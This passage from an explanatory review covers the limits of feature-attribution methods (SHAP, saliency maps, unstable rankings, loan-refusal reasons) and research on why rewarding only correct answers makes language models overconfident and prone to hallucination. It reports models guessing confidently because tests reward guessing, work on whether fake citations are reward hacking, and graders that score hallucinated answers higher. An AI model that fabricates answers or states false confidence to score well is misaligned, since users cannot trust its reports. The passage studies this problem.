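The most promising defence against Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is that real models may not bend as sharply as model B. In the one-feature example, suppose the slope changes by at most β for each unit of x. A model with an attribution of 1 then has a slope of at least 1 − β/2 at the input, so its output is rising there if β is below 2. Model B has no such β, because its slope jumps from 3 to −3. The same reasoning works for Integrated Gradients with many features, but the line from the baseline to the input is usually longer, so β must be smaller.

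Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, a paper they revised in November 2026, drew a more general boundary. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible outputs on other inputs, beyond what the prediction alone had already ruled out. Their results depend on what the user knows about the model in advance:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
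|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Functions with bounded slopes that can change arbitrarily fast | Functions whose slopes are bounded and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |

Apart from the overall average, an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's outputs for people who share at least one feature value with the applicant. A tree with no depth limit can therefore isolate any finite list of people who share no feature values with the applicant in tiny compartments and assign them any outputs without changing the applicant's SHAP values.

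Even an exact attribution can fail to show what a model will do when an input changes. In an additive model, whose output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, SHAP recovers exactly how far each function's value lies above or below its average. But if those functions can be trees of unlimited depth, knowing what an applicant's income contributed doesn't reveal what a slightly different income would contribute.

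The definition of "informative" is also easy to meet. For trees, the proof relies on having more test points than the tree has leaves. A tree with ten levels can have about a thousand leaves, and one with twenty levels about a million. An explanation could meet the definition and still give an applicant almost no information. The theorems also don't establish how deep or how sharply curved everyday models are.

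Smoothness does not remove the problem with irrelevant features either. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, started from this two-feature model, where α is any number except zero:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 6α |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2α |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), fixing x₁ guarantees an output of 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. The average output is 1 − α with nothing fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed and 1 + α with x₂ fixed. Fixing x₁ therefore changes the average by α if it is fixed first and by −α if it is fixed second. SHAP averages these two changes, so x₁ gets a score of zero, while the irrelevant x₂ gets α.

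Létoffé and colleagues built a continuous model with the same scores and a limit on how fast its output can change (Lipschitz continuity). They also showed how to give it as many derivatives as desired. But when a model's output changes slowly, the error in the scores is small in absolute terms. With α = 0.01, the slope in x₁ never exceeds about 1.28, and the irrelevant feature's score is only 0.01. The smoothed version bends within a thin strip around the input, where its slope may change very quickly, so it does not contradict the finding that gradients are informative when there is a limit on how fast the slope can change.

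Günther and colleagues suggest giving users information about the model's stability along with the explanation. Their results on anchors show how much this can matter. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 30,000 and debts below 5,000", together with the percentage of people fitting the rule who get the same decision from the model as the applicant. At 99%, an anchor is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because any particular person could be one of the exceptions. At 100%, it is informative, so an applicant whose debts rise from 3,000 to 4,000 can be sure of the same decision.

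## Have misleading attributions led people to wrong conclusions?

Four years before Bilodeau and colleagues published their theorem on guessing, researchers had evidence that attributions could mislead people. This evidence came from image classifiers, where attributions usually take the form of a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the largest attributions. A map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks convincing, but so would an outline of the bird traced without any model.

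### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depended on the model at all. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. They also trained networks to memorise randomly shuffled labels and compared the resulting maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

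The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradients in a late layer to highlight broad regions of an image. Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each layer, failed. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and Guided BackProp, also failed.

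Scrambling only the network's top layers made the signs of the Integrated Gradients attributions unrelated to the original ones. But a map of their absolute values still showed the bird, because the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel gets zero whatever the network computes, so the map of a white digit on a black background always has the digit's shape.

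These failures have a different mechanism from the one in the theorem, where two different models have the same attributions. In this experiment, the attributions from Integrated Gradients changed, but a person looking at the picture could easily miss the change. The theorem does not cover Guided BackProp, because that method doesn't satisfy completeness.

Later work narrowed the finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, and reports that all of them respond to scrambled weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the task. Even Guided BackProp passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label.

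### Can people spot a flawed model?

A map can depend on the model and still not help anyone find the model's faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models with a known fault. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so that a network estimating bone age learned to rely on the tag. They counted a model as flawed only if adding the tag to other images changed the prediction to the tagged class more than 85% of the time.

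They then scored each saliency map by its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For hand X-rays with the tag, Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 on the flawed model and 0.46 on a normal model that ignored the tag. For dog photographs, the scores were 0.79 and 0.77. A user who saw the tag highlighted in a dog photograph would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it.

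The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants received a warning that the model might rely on irrelevant signals. These were the median ratings for the flawed model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
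| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and TCAV measures the effect of a concept the user names in advance. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model.

SmoothGrad maps did make users slightly more doubtful of the flawed model, but not doubtful enough to reject it. Without a warning, people who saw the maps gave the flawed model a 3 and the normal model a 4, while people with no explanation gave both a 4. The user study did not include SHAP or Integrated Gradients, so it is only indirect evidence about methods that satisfy the axioms. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure success and concludes that some explanations may reveal unknown faults after all.

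### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another.

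The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement varied widely. LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions near an input, produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.90 with SHAP's on images divided into regions. On individual pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

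Two explanations can disagree and both be right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that many methods compute different quantities, so agreement between them would be surprising. Suppose a credit score adds three points per unit of income and one point per unit of savings, and an applicant is one unit above the baseline in income and six above it in savings. The gradient ranks income first, by 3 to 1, because an extra unit of income raises the score more. Integrated Gradients ranks savings first, by 6 to 3, because savings contributed more to this applicant's score. This account fits the results of Krishna and colleagues, who found that the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and that Integrated Gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but that neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second.

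Users risk choosing between explanations without knowing what each one measures. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 67% of the time and the gradient multiplied by the input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date rather than the explanation itself. One participant preferred Integrated Gradients to SmoothGrad as more rigorous "based on the paper and axioms", so axioms can influence which explanations people trust.

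The study's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed no principled way to settle disagreements, comes from only 14 people who had encountered the problem at work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

Some misleading explanations may also be deliberate. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone can build a biased model for which both methods give innocent-looking explanations.

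### Retraining can change the ranking

Even a single method can give different answers when a developer retrains the same kind of model. Three independent researchers, Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads, analysed this problem in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They considered rankings of features by overall importance and asked for three properties:

- **Faithful:** the ranking matches the attributions of each model.
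- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** the ranking has no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness axiom.)

If two features, such as income and savings, carry nearly the same information, one trained model may rely more on income and an equally accurate one more on savings. A complete ranking that is stable across both models has to put one feature first, so it is unfaithful to the model that relies more on the other. The proof is a few lines long because it assumes that such pairs of models exist, so the result's practical importance depends on how often retraining produces them.

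Popular methods based on decision trees can easily produce misleading attributions. XGBoost, for example, builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If two features are highly correlated, the one that the early trees happen to use gets most of the credit, and the random seed can determine which one that is. In a standard breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nuclei with a correlation of 0.98 swapped order in the importance rankings in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Two other measurements had a correlation of 0.82 but swapped in only 2% of comparisons, because one was clearly more important. When the random sampling of rows and columns was turned off, all 50 retrained models gave identical rankings, although new data could still change them.

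Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and found instability in 52 of them (68%). They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of correlated features, even one near the bottom of the ranking, changed order in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20). That test is much easier to meet than a change in the most important feature, which is how they describe the result. Datasets with more features have more pairs that can meet the test, and the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

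Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the SHAP values, treating features with nearly equal averages as tied. This works well when the features differ slightly in importance and there are enough models to detect the difference. For the breast cancer pair above, averages of 25 models still disagreed about 30% of the time. The disagreement disappeared with averages of 50, but the researchers had only 50 models, so there was no second average to compare.

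Changing the type of model can change the explanation too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same person, using 20 datasets. In 76.8% of these pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed. In American census data, sex could be among the top three for one model but not the other, so an auditor looking for sex discrimination might flag only one of them. That could be correct, since the two models may really use sex to different degrees. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further, concluding that even faithful explanations of finished models can be arbitrary, and recommends training models to be interpretable from the start.

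### Cancer trials and risk factors

Evidence of real decisions that went wrong is much harder to find. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* criticises one influential medical study, *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI* (2021). The study used the records of 61,094 people with advanced lung cancer to imitate completed drug trials and find out which rules for admitting patients could be relaxed. It treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares death rates with and without the treatment. A lower ratio means the treatment looks more effective.

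This reading can be wrong, because a rule's effects may cancel out. Suppose two rules, A and B, give these hazard ratios:

| Rules in force | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.75 |
| B only | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.75 |

Adding rule A first lowers the ratio by 0.05, but adding it after rule B raises the ratio by 0.05, so A's Shapley value, the average of the two effects, is zero. Yet dropping A from a trial that uses both rules would lower the ratio from 0.75 to 0.70.

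The study's main result did not depend on this reading alone. According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, relaxing the rules in the simulated trials doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05. Simulating a trial under the new rules directly checks the choice of rules, however the researchers made it. *Data-driven trial design* reports the same kind of check for asthma and chronic lung disease. The researchers chose rules by their Shapley values, then repeated the simulated trials with only those rules, and the estimated treatment effects changed by less than 10%.

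There is no documented case of a patient harmed by these attributions, which is moderately reassuring because the researchers tested their choices on patient records. But the tests were simulations, and a real trial with relaxed rules could turn out differently.

Other medical papers interpret attributions in a way that the theorem shows can be wrong. *Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19* states that a positive SHAP value means a feature increases risk and that zero means it contributes nothing. The study also used methods other than machine learning, which provide some check. *Predicting therapeutic clinical trial enrollment for adult patients*, a study of people with brain tumours, uses the sign of the average Shapley value to tell whether a characteristic makes enrolment more or less likely. It also compares the averages for patients with and without each characteristic, which is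 better evidence of direction than the sign alone. Neither paper shows that a doctor chose the wrong treatment because of an attribution. Finding such a case would require following up the decisions that readers made.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

Refused loan applicants are more at risk from misleading attributions, because American law requires lenders to give them specific and accurate reasons. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated measures of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models on them. Of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, 43.2% would have received a different main reason from at least one of the models. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which would make little difference to an applicant who needs to earn more. In data on 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, they found no pairs of features whose ranking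 was unstable across models, because the correlated features differed clearly in importance.

Averaging many models would make the stated reasons more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. The reasons have to describe the factors the lender used, and a lender usually scores an applicant with one model. If that model relied mainly on salary, an average that ranks salary and bonus equally misstates why the applicant was refused.

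The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, states in *Innovation spotlight providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models* that lenders may not use technology for which they cannot give accurate reasons for adverse decisions. But the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reported that examiners found car lenders who had never validated their methods for selecting reasons. Some of these lenders' models used more than a thousand variables. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025) pointed out that the CFPB had still not specified how lenders should derive reasons from such models.

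The CFPB did not name the lenders' methods, count any wrong reasons or identify anyone harmed by one. The lack of reported harm is little evidence that the methods were safe, because the lenders had not checked them. Applicants are also unlikely to discover a mistake. Someone who pays off a debt because of a refusal letter, and is then refused again, cannot tell whether the first letter was wrong or the improvement was too small. A lender could find out by querying the model with only the debt changed. The CFPB told the lenders to test their methods, and in January 2025 examiners were still reviewing the lenders' reports on their efforts.

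## Does rewarding only correct answers make language models overconfident?

Someone who asks a chatbot for a fact needs to know how likely the answer is to be right, and chatbots are often a poor guide to that. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chatbot DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Kalai's birthday, gave three different wrong dates, even though it was told to answer only if it knew.

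Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that they persist because developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing. The theory behind this explanation comes from weather forecasting.

### Scores that reward an honest forecast

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score forecasts such as "70% chance of rain". Let q be the stated probability, and let a be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (q − a)², and lower is better. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is p expects a score of

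p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so stating any probability other than p makes the expected score worse. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% has an expected score of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

A strictly proper scoring rule gives a forecaster its best expected score only when it reports its true belief. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A forecaster that is 70% confident would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so it would do better by exaggerating.

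The log score is also strictly proper. It is −log q if it rains and −log(1 − q) if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 how convex functions generate proper scores, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery extended the theory to much more general forecasts in 2007.

### Why a guess always pays

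Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a random guess at someone's birthday, which averages 1/365 of a point, scores higher than "I don't know".

A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is

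p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues' text gives 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 20% sure would expect 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points from answering, so it should leave the question blank. At 80% it would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer.

Several national exams have penalized wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to do the same and to state the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. One model can then score best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. If the threshold is hidden, the size of the penalty determines whether a model that abstains often outscores one that rarely does.

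In a survey of ten popular benchmarks, nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, saying "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

The effect on a leaderboard can be large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

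| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini is slightly ahead of the newer model, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. With a one-point penalty for each error, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4. Leaving every question blank would score 0, slightly better than either model. The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so the comparison shows that accuracy alone can miss a large difference in error rates, but not what caused that difference.

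### What training should do to calibration

Calibration means the same thing for answers as for risk scores. Answers to which a model assigns a 70% probability should be right 70% of the time. The theory of scoring rules suggests that the two main stages of training should affect calibration in opposite ways.

A base model is pretrained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the log score. Since the log score is proper, correcting the model's wrong probabilities can lower its loss.

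Post-training then turns the base model into a chatbot. For reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, this usually includes a stage that rewards a correct final answer with 1 point and anything else with 0. Suppose such a model assigns one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. If it gives the answers in those proportions, it earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points on average. If it always gives the first answer, it earns 0.6. The reward therefore trains the model to always give its best guess, so how often it gives an answer no longer indicates how likely that answer is to be right.

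The argument about pretraining has a gap, because a proper score guarantees calibrated probabilities only at the best possible score, which no trained model reaches. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model is calibrated under a weaker condition, which is that no adjustment from a certain simple family would lower its loss. For example, a model that is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident could lower its loss by making its favoured answers a little less likely in those cases. Pretraining should find such easy improvements, but the paper supports this step only with plausible assumptions and proofs of weaker claims.

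To make the adjustment, the model has to estimate how likely each answer is before it starts writing. This is realistic for a one-word reply, but much less so when the model reasons at length first, because the answer then depends on reasoning it has not yet produced. The theory therefore predicts calibration in base models that answer directly, but does not predict it after reasoning or post-training.

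### Measuring calibration

The best-known evidence is two plots in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but they matched less closely after reinforcement learning. This fits the prediction. However, GPT-4's later training relied heavily on human preferences, so the plots don't isolate the effect of rewarding only correct answers.

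Calibration also varied between generations of models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the American medical licensing exam, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right only 55% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran a broader test on open-ended questions. They sampled many answers to each question and used another language model to reduce each answer to a short form, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They took the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They compared base and post-trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, asking the models to answer with a single word, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. Only base models answering in a word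 or a sentence were reliably calibrated.

This supports the theory well, since the theory had singled out those two combinations. It also complicates the case against right-or-wrong rewards, because base models lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step, even though nobody had rewarded them for correct answers.

### Adding a Brier term to the reward

A more direct test is to change the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q after each answer and trained it on

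reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99 points, and a wrong one loses 0.81.

With a Brier term in the reward, the best strategy is to give the most likely answer and report its true probability. A model that reports its true chance p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² points on average, which increases with p. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence makes the Brier term perfect but earns no points overall.

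Damani and colleagues' guarantee would fail if the log score replaced the Brier term. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 points on average for correctness and lose 0.69 for uncertainty, a total of −0.19. A nonsense answer given with zero confidence would score 0, so nonsense would do better on average whenever the best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. The guarantee therefore requires a score that is bounded as well as proper.

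The Brier reward amounts to averaging the score on an exam with penalties over every confidence threshold. Suppose an examiner picks the threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1, gives 1 − t points for a right answer and takes away t points for a wrong one. Answering still raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. A model that answers whenever its stated confidence q exceeds t will average q − q²/2 points if its answer is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong, which is exactly half of Damani and colleagues' reward.

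They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of them, one or both of the necessary paragraphs were missing. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right:

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error |
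|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on the trained task and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a similar experiment on mathematics problems, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy from 72.9% to 72.7%.

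The base model's results are more surprising because its stated confidence was already badly wrong. Proper scoring in pretraining rewards accurate next-token probabilities, but the confidence a model states when asked can be quite different from those probabilities. The right-or-wrong reward even lowered calibration error on the trained task, because accuracy rose closer to the model's high confidence. Calibration got worse on the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed.

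Other figures in the study suggest how much the model's overconfidence grew. After right-or-wrong training, its average Brier score was 0.37 on the trained task and 0.46 elsewhere. These are also its error rates, as one would expect if its stated confidence was almost always 100%. The base model's average confidence was at most about 93%, so the training raised the confidence of an already very overconfident model to nearly 100%. The training did not reward high stated confidence, because the researchers asked for a confidence figure only when they tested the model.

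Part of the gain might have come from having the model analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence. Damani and colleagues checked this by asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to do the same, which reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. Changing the reward therefore removed most of the error, which is strong evidence that the original reward was why the overconfidence persisted.

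The fix worked less well on unfamiliar questions. Stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average (an error of 0.21), and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in answers that contradicted each other.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found the same overconfidence in wrong answers after training that rewarded only correct ones, but they argue that improving accuracy and reducing calibration error require conflicting changes to a model's weights. They therefore train for accuracy and calibration separately, and report accuracy as high as with ordinary training and better calibration than rival methods.

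This does not contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which describes the best possible outcome of training. The two aims can still conflict during training, even if the final outcome could satisfy both. The model's starting point also matters. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models tend to begin with a narrow range of stated confidence, so they rarely try other values that training could reward. Teaching them to use a wider range first, with targets based on how often their own repeated attempts succeeded, improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

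*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes another approach, which doesn't ask the model to state its confidence. The reward encourages correct answers to agree with the model's other attempts at the same question and wrong answers to disagree with them. Agreement between attempts is then the measure of confidence, as it was in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests.

A developer may also want some bias in a model's confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration, then describes a range of others designed to favour overconfidence or underconfidence. In experiments, models tended to develop the bias their reward favoured. Underconfidence might suit a model that gives medical advice, for example, if a false assurance is worse than an unnecessary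 second opinion.

### Why base models hallucinate

Better rewards cannot give a model a fact it never learned. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with recognising them to show how often a base model must invent such facts.

Suppose there are V true statements and E plausible false ones. The recognition test draws half its items from the training text, which contains no errors, and half at random from the false statements. A base model can take this test by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E. The theorem is

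share of false statements in the model's output ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training text that does.

The proof considers the two kinds of mistake on the test:

- **Accepting a false statement.** Each one that the model accepts has a probability above 1/E. If it accepts 10% of all false statements, they make up at least 10% of its output.
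- **Rejecting a true statement.** If 10% of the training text falls below the cut-off, a calibrated model must also have 10% of its output there. True statements can fill at most V/E of that, because there are only V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest must be false.

The error rate is doubled because each kind of item makes up half the test. For birthdays, V/E is small because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one.

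*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contains an earlier theorem that gives a lower bound on the hallucination rate for facts that follow no pattern. The theorem uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. In the 2025 version, correction terms weaken the bound by about 12 percentage points with a million training examples, but only about two with 100 million.

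The original theorem uses an unusual definition of a fact: any statement that the source of the training documents could produce, whether or not it is true (*Innovation*, 2026). By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia does not contain.

Some hallucinations have causes other than missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, reliably counts letters, so Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to a weakness of V3.

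### Must every model hallucinate?

Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not apply to a model that says "I don't know", although their paper's title might suggest otherwise. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and declines everything else would never hallucinate.

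Such a program is badly miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, since its output looks nothing like the training text. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, describes the extreme case of a model that always says "I don't know". This model makes no errors and its answers aren't overconfident, but its δ is close to 1. A chatbot can therefore be miscalibrated as an imitation of text and still report its confidence accurately.

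*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses the theory of computation to reach a stronger conclusion. It defines hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a computable function that gives the correct answers, and proves that no model can learn all such functions. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that, under this result, every computable model fails on some correct-answer function at every stage of its training, and fails on infinitely many inputs for another.

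The proof uses a diagonal argument. It pairs each successive version of the model during training with a different question from a list of all possible questions, and defines the correct answer to that question as one that differs from that version's answer. Every version is therefore wrong at least once. The correct answers in this construction depend on the model's own answers, whereas people's real birthdays were fixed before the model was trained. The definition also leaves little room for abstaining, because "I don't know" doesn't match any definite answer.

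Errors can also be infinite in number but very rare in use. If a model failed on every question longer than a million words, it would fail on infinitely many questions, but few users would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that with enough good training data, the probability of an error can become negligible even though the theorem holds.

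In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Michal Karpowicz presents a theorem about how a model combines the knowledge held in its different parts. When those parts compete over a fact they share, no method of combining them can be truthful, keep every relevant part involved, add no confidence beyond what the parts supplied, and still give the best available answer. The theorem establishes excess confidence, by an amount that depends on how one divides the model into parts. Karpowicz stresses that it does not prove that the answer will be false. This makes the theorem hard to use to predict how often a chatbot will be wrong.

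All these theorems appeared after chatbots were known for making things up, so they explain that failure but did not predict it. The theory of proper scoring comes closer to a prediction, because it was complete long before anyone trained a chatbot and it identified which rewards would fail to encourage honest reports of confidence.

### Have the tests changed?

Some tests now penalise errors. Horokh and Rizzo report that in 2026 Anthropic used a net score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under that rule, a model gets the best average score by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, a threshold that is too low for some uses. Horokh and Rizzo therefore favour an "open rubric", where the model sees the scoring in advance and the penalties can vary by question.

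Kalai's group tested this idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The experiments used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, according to *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the code notes for a later version of their paper. All four models abstained more often when told that abstaining would earn partial credit.

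The group also tried a simple remedy for hallucination, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers differ. The remedy reduced both hallucinations and right answers. It raised the models' net scores with the open rubric but lowered them without that rubric. A developer whose model faced only the usual tests would therefore have a reason to leave the remedy out.

But grading by rubric does not always favour honesty. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether language models using rubrics score correct medical answers above hallucinated ones. With a generic rubric and one grading model, the hallucinated answer scored higher in 16.4% of the easy pairs and 22.4% of the medium ones, and many other pairs tied. Replacing right-or-wrong marks with partial credit can therefore reward a convincing falsehood that the grader fails to recognise.

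Models released in 2026 differed widely in how often they guessed. In May the website Live in the Future published results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Since GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all questions correctly, it must have answered about 37% wrongly and declined about 6%. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the gap suggests that accuracy-based leaderboards do not force every developer to make the same choice about guessing.

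Hallucinations have caused real harm. Horokh and Rizzo mention invented court cases and cite a 2025 report that a judge fined the MyPillow founder's lawyers over an error-filled filing. It is harder to show that right-or-wrong grading caused any particular falsehood. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them experimentally. The 2026 study is designed to compare questions about obscure but real subjects with questions that have no answer. A model knows about equally little in both cases, but the honest response differs, so a difference in its behaviour would be evidence about incentives, not just ignorance.

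## Can a model be trained to report how much it does not know?

With the right reward, a model can learn to report 50% confidence in answers that are right half the time. But a person or model can say 50% either because they know the odds or because they don't. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times may know that its chance of landing heads is one half. Someone holding a bent coin for the first time may also say 50%, but only because they have no reason to favour either side. A few tosses would probably change the second person's forecast but not the first person's.

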